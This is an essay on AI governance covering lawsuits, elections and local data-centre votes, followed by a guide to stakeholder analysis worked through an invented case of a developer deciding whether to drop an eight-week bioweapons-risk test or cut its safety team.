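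The filing alone did not stop anything, and Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out that people could keep using the existing chatbots. A judge who wanted to grant the request would have to define "more capable", since a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at something else. The order would also cover only five companies, so the plaintiffs would need to show that it would make people safer even if developers in China continued.

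The companies can also argue that judges should leave the matter to elected politicians. OpenAI did so in an earlier case, when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company demonstrated adequate safety measures. According to the resident's article in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but leaving the question to Congress may in practice leave things as they are.

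Some other plaintiffs have a better claim to represent people. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users, and also asked the court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. In most American states, voters elect the attorney general and can vote them out. But each attorney general represents only their own state's residents, not everyone a self-improving model might endanger.

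### Races in which AI mattered

Voters did elect several people with strong views on AI. The clearest examples are Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, because voters could find out what both men had done about AI itself. They wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws, and both won House seats with help from Public First. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Rutinel had made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign.

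In the larger contests, candidates talked mostly about data centres. Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott, the Texas governor, after attacking his record on them and promising to stop new construction. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he had criticised for supporting tax breaks for the industry.

AI doesn't fully explain either result. Democrats won in many places that year, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, called the election a referendum on Trump and the economy. Abbott lost even though he had already announced a halt to new data centre permits. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, thought a tougher stance might have helped Abbott, but wouldn't say it would have won him the election. The Conversation's survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and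 demographic differences. But this is a correlation, and voters who disliked Trump may have come to dislike data centres because he praised them.

Elections are also a crude way to give instructions. Someone who voted for Hinojosa may have wanted lower bills, fewer data centres, better schools or a different governor. Hinojosa can't tell from her vote total how many of her voters wanted stricter tests for bioweapons.

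### Neighbours who can say no

Residents did much better when they could vote on data centres directly. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data centre measures, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Mills counts 27 successful measures that restricted or opposed development and 13 failed measures that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra layer of review. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens initiated more than half of the measures. It also quotes an opposition group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

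Olson's theory accounts for much of this. A town has far fewer people than a country, many of them know one another, and a data centre may affect each of them through noise, water and electricity bills. Residents also have leverage because a builder often needs the council to change the local land-use plan and cannot proceed if it refuses. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a meeting in a room for 80, less than two weeks after learning of a proposed data centre. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the plan for the site, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

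This power has limits. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* says many of the November measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or last only for a fixed period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. In Ohio, which held about half of the ballot measures, WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) says projects with permits will probably go ahead largely as planned.

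Developers can also resist local opposition. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion project, but construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

Nobody knows exactly how much data center construction opponents have prevented. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. The same group found 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only cancellations, yet its total is much higher. About half of that $260 billion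 fell between July and September, but McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates that only $64 billion of investment was halted in that quarter.

Part of the gap may come from undisclosed investment figures. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that Heatmap calls its own total a likely undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But a company that loses one site may build on another, and some of the cancelled projects would probably have failed without any protest. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $700 billion on construction and equipment in 2026. Because companies spread the cost of a large project over several years, dividing $260 billion by that figure does not show that residents stopped a third of the industry's growth.

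### Does stopping a data centre make AI safer?

Most people who oppose data centres do so for reasons other than AI safety. When The Conversation's researchers asked opponents why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, and only some of them had catastrophic risks in mind.

A company can therefore satisfy many opponents by building its own power supply, using less water and paying for improvements to the grid, without changing how it tests its models. A bill that would make large data centres cover their own grid costs passed a House committee by 52 votes to 0 in July. These measures are worthwhile, but a developer could adopt all of them and still release a dangerous model.

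Local limits make computing capacity scarcer, which might slow the development of frontier models, but they restrict computing for hospital records as well as for training dangerous models. Scarcity could also harm safety work directly, and neighbours have no say in how a developer divides the loss. Suppose a developer planned for 100 units of computing capacity, with 5 for safety research, and loses 4 because a project is cancelled. If it spreads the loss evenly, safety research keeps 4.8 units. If it protects its products by taking the whole loss from safety research, 1 unit remains.

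Some data centre construction will move to places where residents have less power, though it has met resistance abroad too. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that officials in Seoul want new sites to have the consent of most residents within 200 metres. The proposal uses distance to apply the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Distance works quite well for noise and battery fires, but for the risk of a pandemic the radius would have to cover the whole planet.

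The effect on politicians may be more useful. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the election that members of Congress would now fear voters' anger about AI more than the industry's money, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. A legislator who has seen the data centre results might support mandatory safety tests partly to look tough on AI companies. But voting for cheaper electricity could look just as tough, and more voters would notice.

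Safety campaigners could try to connect the two causes. In the logging conflict that Zietsma and Winn studied, environmentalists had little legal power, so they allied with First Nations, who had outstanding claims to almost all the forest land. The First Nations had legal standing but had struggled to get political attention, which the environmentalists' protests attracted. Residents with a vote on a data centre have similar power over something developers need. Campaigners might persuade a state to allow new data centres only for developers that accept independent safety tests. A single town would probably lack the legal authority and expertise to enforce such a condition. The alliance would also be fragile, because a resident who joined to stop the noise has little reason to hold out for bioweapons tests once the developer offers to build somewhere else.

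## How to carry out a stakeholder analysis

Safety campaigners could carry out a stakeholder analysis before relying on an alliance with a data centre's neighbours. The analyst works out who can affect a decision or will be affected by it, what each party wants, and what each could do about it.

There is little evidence that stakeholder analyses improve decisions. *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques* (Bryson, 2004) cites Paul Nutt's study of 400 strategic decisions, half of which failed, largely because the people making them neglected stakeholders' interests and information. That shows neglect is harmful, but not that a formal analysis prevents it, and Bryson concedes that critics could fairly complain about the lack of strong evidence. The better argument is that an analysis takes little effort compared with the harm a failed decision can do. *How to do (or not to do) ...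 A stakeholder analysis* (Varvasovszky and Brugha, 2000) estimates that a quick one takes a few weeks and a thorough one a few months.

Published guides divide the work differently, but seven steps cover most of it:

1. Fix the decision, who will make it and the date.
2. List the parties.
3. Record what each party supplies, wants and could withhold.
4. Look for alternatives to each supply, and for possible alliances.
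5. Rate the parties.
6. Check the results with the parties themselves.
7. Repeat the analysis when something changes.

### Fixing the decision and listing the parties

Suppose a frontier developer could release a new model on 1 March. In its safety framework, the developer promised to spend eight weeks testing whether the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, which would delay the release until 26 April. On 15 February the chief executive will decide whether to keep the test or replace it with a two-day automated check.

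The dates matter because a party that could ruin the company next year may be unable to do anything by 26 April. The wording of the decision also matters. In *Who's in and why?*, Reed, Graves and colleagues (2009) describe a circular problem in which analysts need an issue before they can identify its stakeholders, but an issue they choose alone may reflect their own interests. Their project on the British uplands dealt with this by first consulting a few organisations, who persuaded the team to concentrate on heather burning. People consulted about the eight-week test might ask why the company is considering only two options.

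The analyst also has to decide whether to list an organisation as one stakeholder or several. Varvasovszky and Brugha would treat a health ministry as one actor in a national policy on road injuries, but as several in a plan to decentralise health services, because its divisions would then want different things. Bryson warns that "the Government" is usually a "phantom stakeholder", because it rarely has a stake as a whole, though particular parts of it may. For the eight-week test, the analyst should list the state attorney general who enforces the framework rather than "the authorities".

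A common way to extend the list is snowball sampling, in which the analyst asks each interviewee to name other stakeholders. Varvasovszky used it to study alcohol policy in Hungary and found almost 30 stakeholders. But interviewees mostly name people they know. If the analyst starts with the developer's head of sales, the list will fill up with customers and investors, and probably nobody will mention the hospitals that would treat the victims of an engineered virus.

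Starting from the possible harm helps. Reed and colleagues describe a project on wild deer in which researchers first asked the people who manage deer whom the animals affect, as well as who else manages them, and identified more than 60 organisations. Another remedy, "radical transactiveness", means deliberately opening a dialogue with people an organisation would normally consider remote, weak or illegitimate. Both remedies take time, and neither fully solves the problem when the danger is a pandemic, because the analyst can interview hospital staff and epidemiologists but not everyone a virus might kill.

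### Recording what each party could do

The invented facts below are what the analyst might have after a first round of interviews.

| Party | What it supplies | What it wants | What it could do | What the company could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Nothing | The company's customers | Release a similar model in late March | Compete on something other than speed |
| Ten safety researchers | This test and the next model's tests | To keep the test | Resign with a month's notice | Replace them in about six months |
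| Investor | $2 billion, due in June | A release before it pays | Refuse to pay in June | Accept less money from others |
| Large customer | $600 million a year, a fifth of revenue | The new model by 31 March, when its contract ends | Move to the rival | Offer a short extension |
| State regulator | No approval that the release needs | Compliance with the framework | Sue if the company breaks it | Rewrite the framework first |
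| The public | Custom and general acceptance | Safety, and for many people a better model | Very little by 26 April | Carry on without consulting it |

The investor has been asking for a fast release but has no obvious reason to oppose the test, because 26 April is well before June. The customer is the main difficulty because its contract ends during the delay. If it agreed to extend its old contract by a month, to 30 April, it would have the new model before the extension ran out.

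The researchers have less power over this decision than their skills suggest. The company needs them to run the test but can drop it without them, so refusing to work on it would achieve nothing. Their leverage comes from being able to resign, because the company couldn't test the next model properly without them.

The parties also affect one another. The customer's threat is serious only because the rival will soon have a similar model. The researchers know whether the company skipped the test and the regulator can sue, so they could do more together than alone. But if they acted only after the release, the model would already be on sale.

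### The power-interest grid

The most familiar way to display this information is a grid that sorts parties by their power over a decision and their interest in it. Ivey Business Journal's *Managing Partnership Misfits* traces the approach to a 1991 conference paper by Aubrey Mendelow. Bryson uses a version by Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann, in which a planning group writes each party's name on a sticky label and moves the labels until everyone accepts their positions.

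| | Less power | More power |
|---|---|---|
| **More interest** | Subjects: the public | Players: the customer, the researchers, the rival |
| **Less interest** | Crowd: a small customer happy with the old model | Context setters: the investor, the regulator |

Reed and colleagues explain that the usual advice is to cultivate the players, watch the context setters and spend little time on the crowd. Subjects can become influential by forming alliances.

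"Interest" can mean either attention or stake, and the meaning an analyst chooses can change a party's category. In Varvasovszky and Brugha's table for Hungary, the Association of Spirit Producers has a low interest in a national alcohol policy, although the policy's likely effect on it is high. The public has a large stake in the eight-week test but has never heard of it. An analyst who measures attention would therefore classify billions of people as crowd instead of subjects.

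The grid also doesn't show whether each party supports or opposes a proposal. Bryson suggests a separate grid of support and opposition for every proposal, but even that can mislead. The rival would want the company to keep the test, because the rival would then have the market to itself for about a month. Yet the rival's planned release is the main reason the company might drop the test.

### Threat and cooperation

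In 1991, Grant Savage and three colleagues proposed a different matrix, based on how much a party could threaten an organisation and how much it might cooperate, with a strategy for each combination.

| | Less potential to cooperate | More potential to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Less potential threat** | Marginal: monitor | Supportive: involve |
| **More potential threat** | Non-supportive: defend against | Mixed blessing: collaborate with |

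An open textbook from AtlanticOER gives employees and customers as examples of mixed blessings. The large customer fits well, since it could leave or agree to an extension. This matrix is more useful than the power-interest grid for deciding how to approach a stakeholder, because it prompts the analyst to look for possible agreements as well as threats.

An analyst using the matrix has to specify whose plans are under threat. A sales director who wants to release on 1 March sees the researchers as a threat and the customer as an ally, while the head of safety sees the reverse. The matrix also does not account for what the company owes anyone. The public's lives are at risk, but they can neither threaten the release nor do much to help with it by 26 April, so a company following the matrix would only monitor them.

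### Network maps

Network maps show connections that both tables leave out. The simplest version is a table that lists every party in both the rows and the columns, with a word in each cell describing the relationship, such as "conflict" or "cooperation". Bryson's influence diagrams use arrows to show who influences whom. For the eight-week test, arrows would run from the rival to the customer, from the customer to the chief executive, and from the researchers to the regulator.

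Social network analysis replaces the words with numbers, usually from interviews or questionnaires, and uses them to calculate who is central, who is marginal and who forms a cluster. Strong ties tend to carry influence, while weak ties are better at carrying new information between groups. A researcher who occasionally talks to someone in the regulator's office might therefore matter more than the thin line on the map suggests.

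The uplands project shows how much these maps depend on the analyst's choices. Its team interviewed 80 people in the Peak District about their relationships, and first selected participants by their centrality and the strength of their ties. After stakeholders reviewed the selection, the team grouped people by whether they had ties to the same others and chose a different set of participants, though both methods were reasonable. A map also can't show ties that people conceal, and people with no connections to a decision can still die because of it.

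### Why a total score misleads

Many analysts would like a single score for each party. Suppose they rate three parties, one of them a customer, from 1 to 5 on the attributes that Mitchell and colleagues used to explain whom managers listen to. The customer gets a 1 for legitimacy because its contract gives it no right to decide how the company tests for bioweapons risks.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Sum | Product |
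|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer that wants the test dropped | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| State regulator | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 48 |
| People exposed to the model's risks | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 |

Adding the ratings gives all three parties the same score. Multiplying them puts the regulator ahead but leaves the customer and the exposed public tied at 25, even though the customer could remove a fifth of the company's revenue within weeks and the public can do almost nothing. In both calculations, a high rating for legitimacy makes up for a low rating for power, even though having a legitimate claim doesn't give a party the means to act on it.

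The scale also affects the scores. If the ratings ran from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 for the customer, 18 for the regulator and 0 for the public. The customer would have the same power as before, but its score of 0 would suggest that the company could ignore it.

It is better to list influencers and claimants separately, and to rank the influencers by how much they could change the decision in time. The customer belongs near the top of the influencer list, the public near the top of the claimant list, and the regulator on both. Separate lists don't resolve conflicts between the two groups, but combining them into a single total would hide those conflicts.

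Different analysts will also give different ratings. If one rated the regulator's urgency 2 instead of 3, the regulator's sum would fall to 10, putting it last, while its product would fall to 32 and still be the highest. Reed and colleagues found that interest and influence ratings contain many hidden assumptions and are hard to replicate. The uplands team asked stakeholders to do the sorting, but they put the same organisations into so many different categories that the results were meaningless.

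Ratings are easier to challenge when analysts use written criteria and record their reasons. For example, a 4 for power might mean "could delay the next release by at least three months". Two analysts can then rate the parties separately and check whether their disagreements would change the advice. Even if they agree, they could both be wrong, for example because they both believed a customer's bluff.

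### Checking with the parties

Asking the parties can correct mistakes that rating alone would not reveal. In the example, the customer's purchasing department insists on having the new model by 31 March, but its security team tells the analyst it would rather wait for the test results. "Would you sign a one-month extension?" is a more useful question than "Do you support the test?" because the answer commits the customer to something.

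Some parties will conceal what they want. Varvasovszky and Brugha warn that a stakeholder may express support for a policy while secretly obstructing it. The customer has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to leave, and confidentiality agreements may stop the researchers from explaining their concerns to an outside analyst. Anonymous interviews can help, and so can comparing what people say with contracts and past behaviour. A customer that has threatened to leave three times and renewed each time is probably bluffing again, but the threat may be real this time if the rival now has a better model.

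If a stakeholder won't talk, Bryson suggests a role play in which members of the planning team act as that stakeholder. They ask how they would react to a proposal and what would make them support it more. This can expose a careless plan, but a company's staff playing a regulator may just act out their own assumptions about it.

Showing people the results lets them correct errors, but Varvasovszky and Brugha caution that it may also change their position. A customer that learned the company had rated its power at 5 would have good reason to ask for more. The analyst can avoid this by showing each party only a summary of its own interview, but then nobody outside the team can challenge the ratings.

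### Repeating the analysis

A stakeholder analysis goes out of date, and Brugha and Varvasovszky's *Stakeholder Analysis* (2000) accepts that it is useful for predicting events only for a limited time. The Hungarian study therefore included a forecast that the spirit producers would lose influence, partly because their most prominent leader, a member of parliament, was seriously ill. In the invented case, if the rival postponed its own release until May, the customer would have no better alternative on 31 March and would lose much of its power.

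The results can also change when the developer asks a different question, such as whether to cut its safety team from ten people to three while keeping the eight-week test for now. Harrison and St. John (1996), in *Managing and Partnering with External Stakeholders*, point out that a firm's strategy affects which stakeholders matter to it. For example, the supplier of a critical part becomes important when a firm stops making that part itself.

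| Party | Dropping the eight-week test | Cutting the safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Its release date puts pressure on the company | It could hire the people who lose their jobs |
| Safety researchers | They can threaten to resign | Most of them have no job left to withhold |
| Investor | Either release date suits it | It may welcome the saving or fear a lawsuit |
| Large customer | It wants the model by 31 March | It gets nothing sooner, and may not notice |
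| State regulator | It can sue over a missing test | It may have no breach to act on for months |
| The public | Faces more risk from one model | Faces more risk from every later model |

The safety researchers' threat to resign is much weaker now because the company already wants seven of them to leave. The three it is keeping have some leverage, as do engineers on other teams who might leave in sympathy, so each group needs its own row. The customer put the most pressure on the company over the test, but it has little reason to get involved now. The regulator can still hold the company to its framework, but only after the smaller team fails to do something the framework requires.

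On these facts, cutting the team would probably do more lasting damage to safety than dropping one test, and it would meet less immediate resistance. An analyst who reused the first set of ratings would miss this, because those ratings show a powerful group of researchers ready to defend the safety programme.

### Published analyses of AI

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* relied on interviews. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, instead analysed AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the computing, data, models and services behind an AI product. They used existing datasets and information about companies' products to identify six roles:

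- infrastructure providers
- data providers
- model providers
- intermediaries
- companies that offer AI products to users
- the users themselves

They then worked through an invented case. A hospital uses one company's model to transcribe doctors' speech and another's to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription worse for doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, and the sepsis model misjudges some patients. Several hospitals then end their contracts with the sepsis model's maker, which may not know that the other company caused the problem.

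For three kinds of market, Hopkins and colleagues asked who could get the harm stopped, repaired, compensated or prevented. If one firm controls the whole chain, it can find and fix the fault fairly easily, but it has little reason to admit responsibility. The hospital also can't reject just one part of the package. If one firm supplies all the models but a separate company runs the records system, that company may notice the change and negotiate a repair. In a competitive market, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but the replacement may depend on the same faulty transcription.

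This is a useful warning against equating the power to leave with the power to solve a problem. But the study involved no interviews, surveys or fieldwork. Its conclusions are predictions from a hypothetical case, and real hospitals might behave differently. Its purpose is also narrower than that of an analysis of frontier safety. It sets aside threats to national security and public safety, concentrates on power and urgency more than legitimacy, and treats regulators as outside the supply chain. An analyst who copied its six roles for the eight-week test would leave out the state regulator and everyone who doesn't use AI.

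### Who does the analysis, and what for

A safety researcher who analysed the eight-week test would know which risks it covers, but might overrate the danger of dropping it. Somebody from sales might overrate the customer's threat. Varvasovszky and Brugha recommend mixed teams, in which outsiders question insiders' assumptions and insiders explain the context. An outsider can still depend on the company for access and payment, and may come to favour a particular result during the work. The team should therefore disclose who chose and paid its members, which helps readers allow for bias but doesn't remove it.

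The purpose of a stakeholder analysis can be a bigger problem than who carries it out. Reed and colleagues write that businesses have mainly used it to "mobilise, neutralise or defeat stakeholders", while development and conservation workers have increasingly used it to give weaker groups more influence. The uplands team learned from its network interviews that one man was widely distrusted, and kept him out of its discussion groups partly because some people would have been afraid to speak in front of him. That was reasonable, but a developer could use the same kind of information to exclude its most effective critic.

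Bryson's participation planning matrix offers a partial safeguard. It has five levels of involvement, each with its own promise to stakeholders, from keeping them informed to carrying out whatever they decide. A developer could publish the level it has chosen for each party, so that critics would know whether they were helping to make a decision or only hearing about it. But the developer could still keep a private analysis of how to divide its opponents.

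Critics can also analyse the company themselves, and Bryson notes that the power-interest grid can help advance the interests of people with little power. But critics would lack some of the most important facts. In the eight-week test, they probably wouldn't know when the customer's contract ends or that its security team would prefer to wait.
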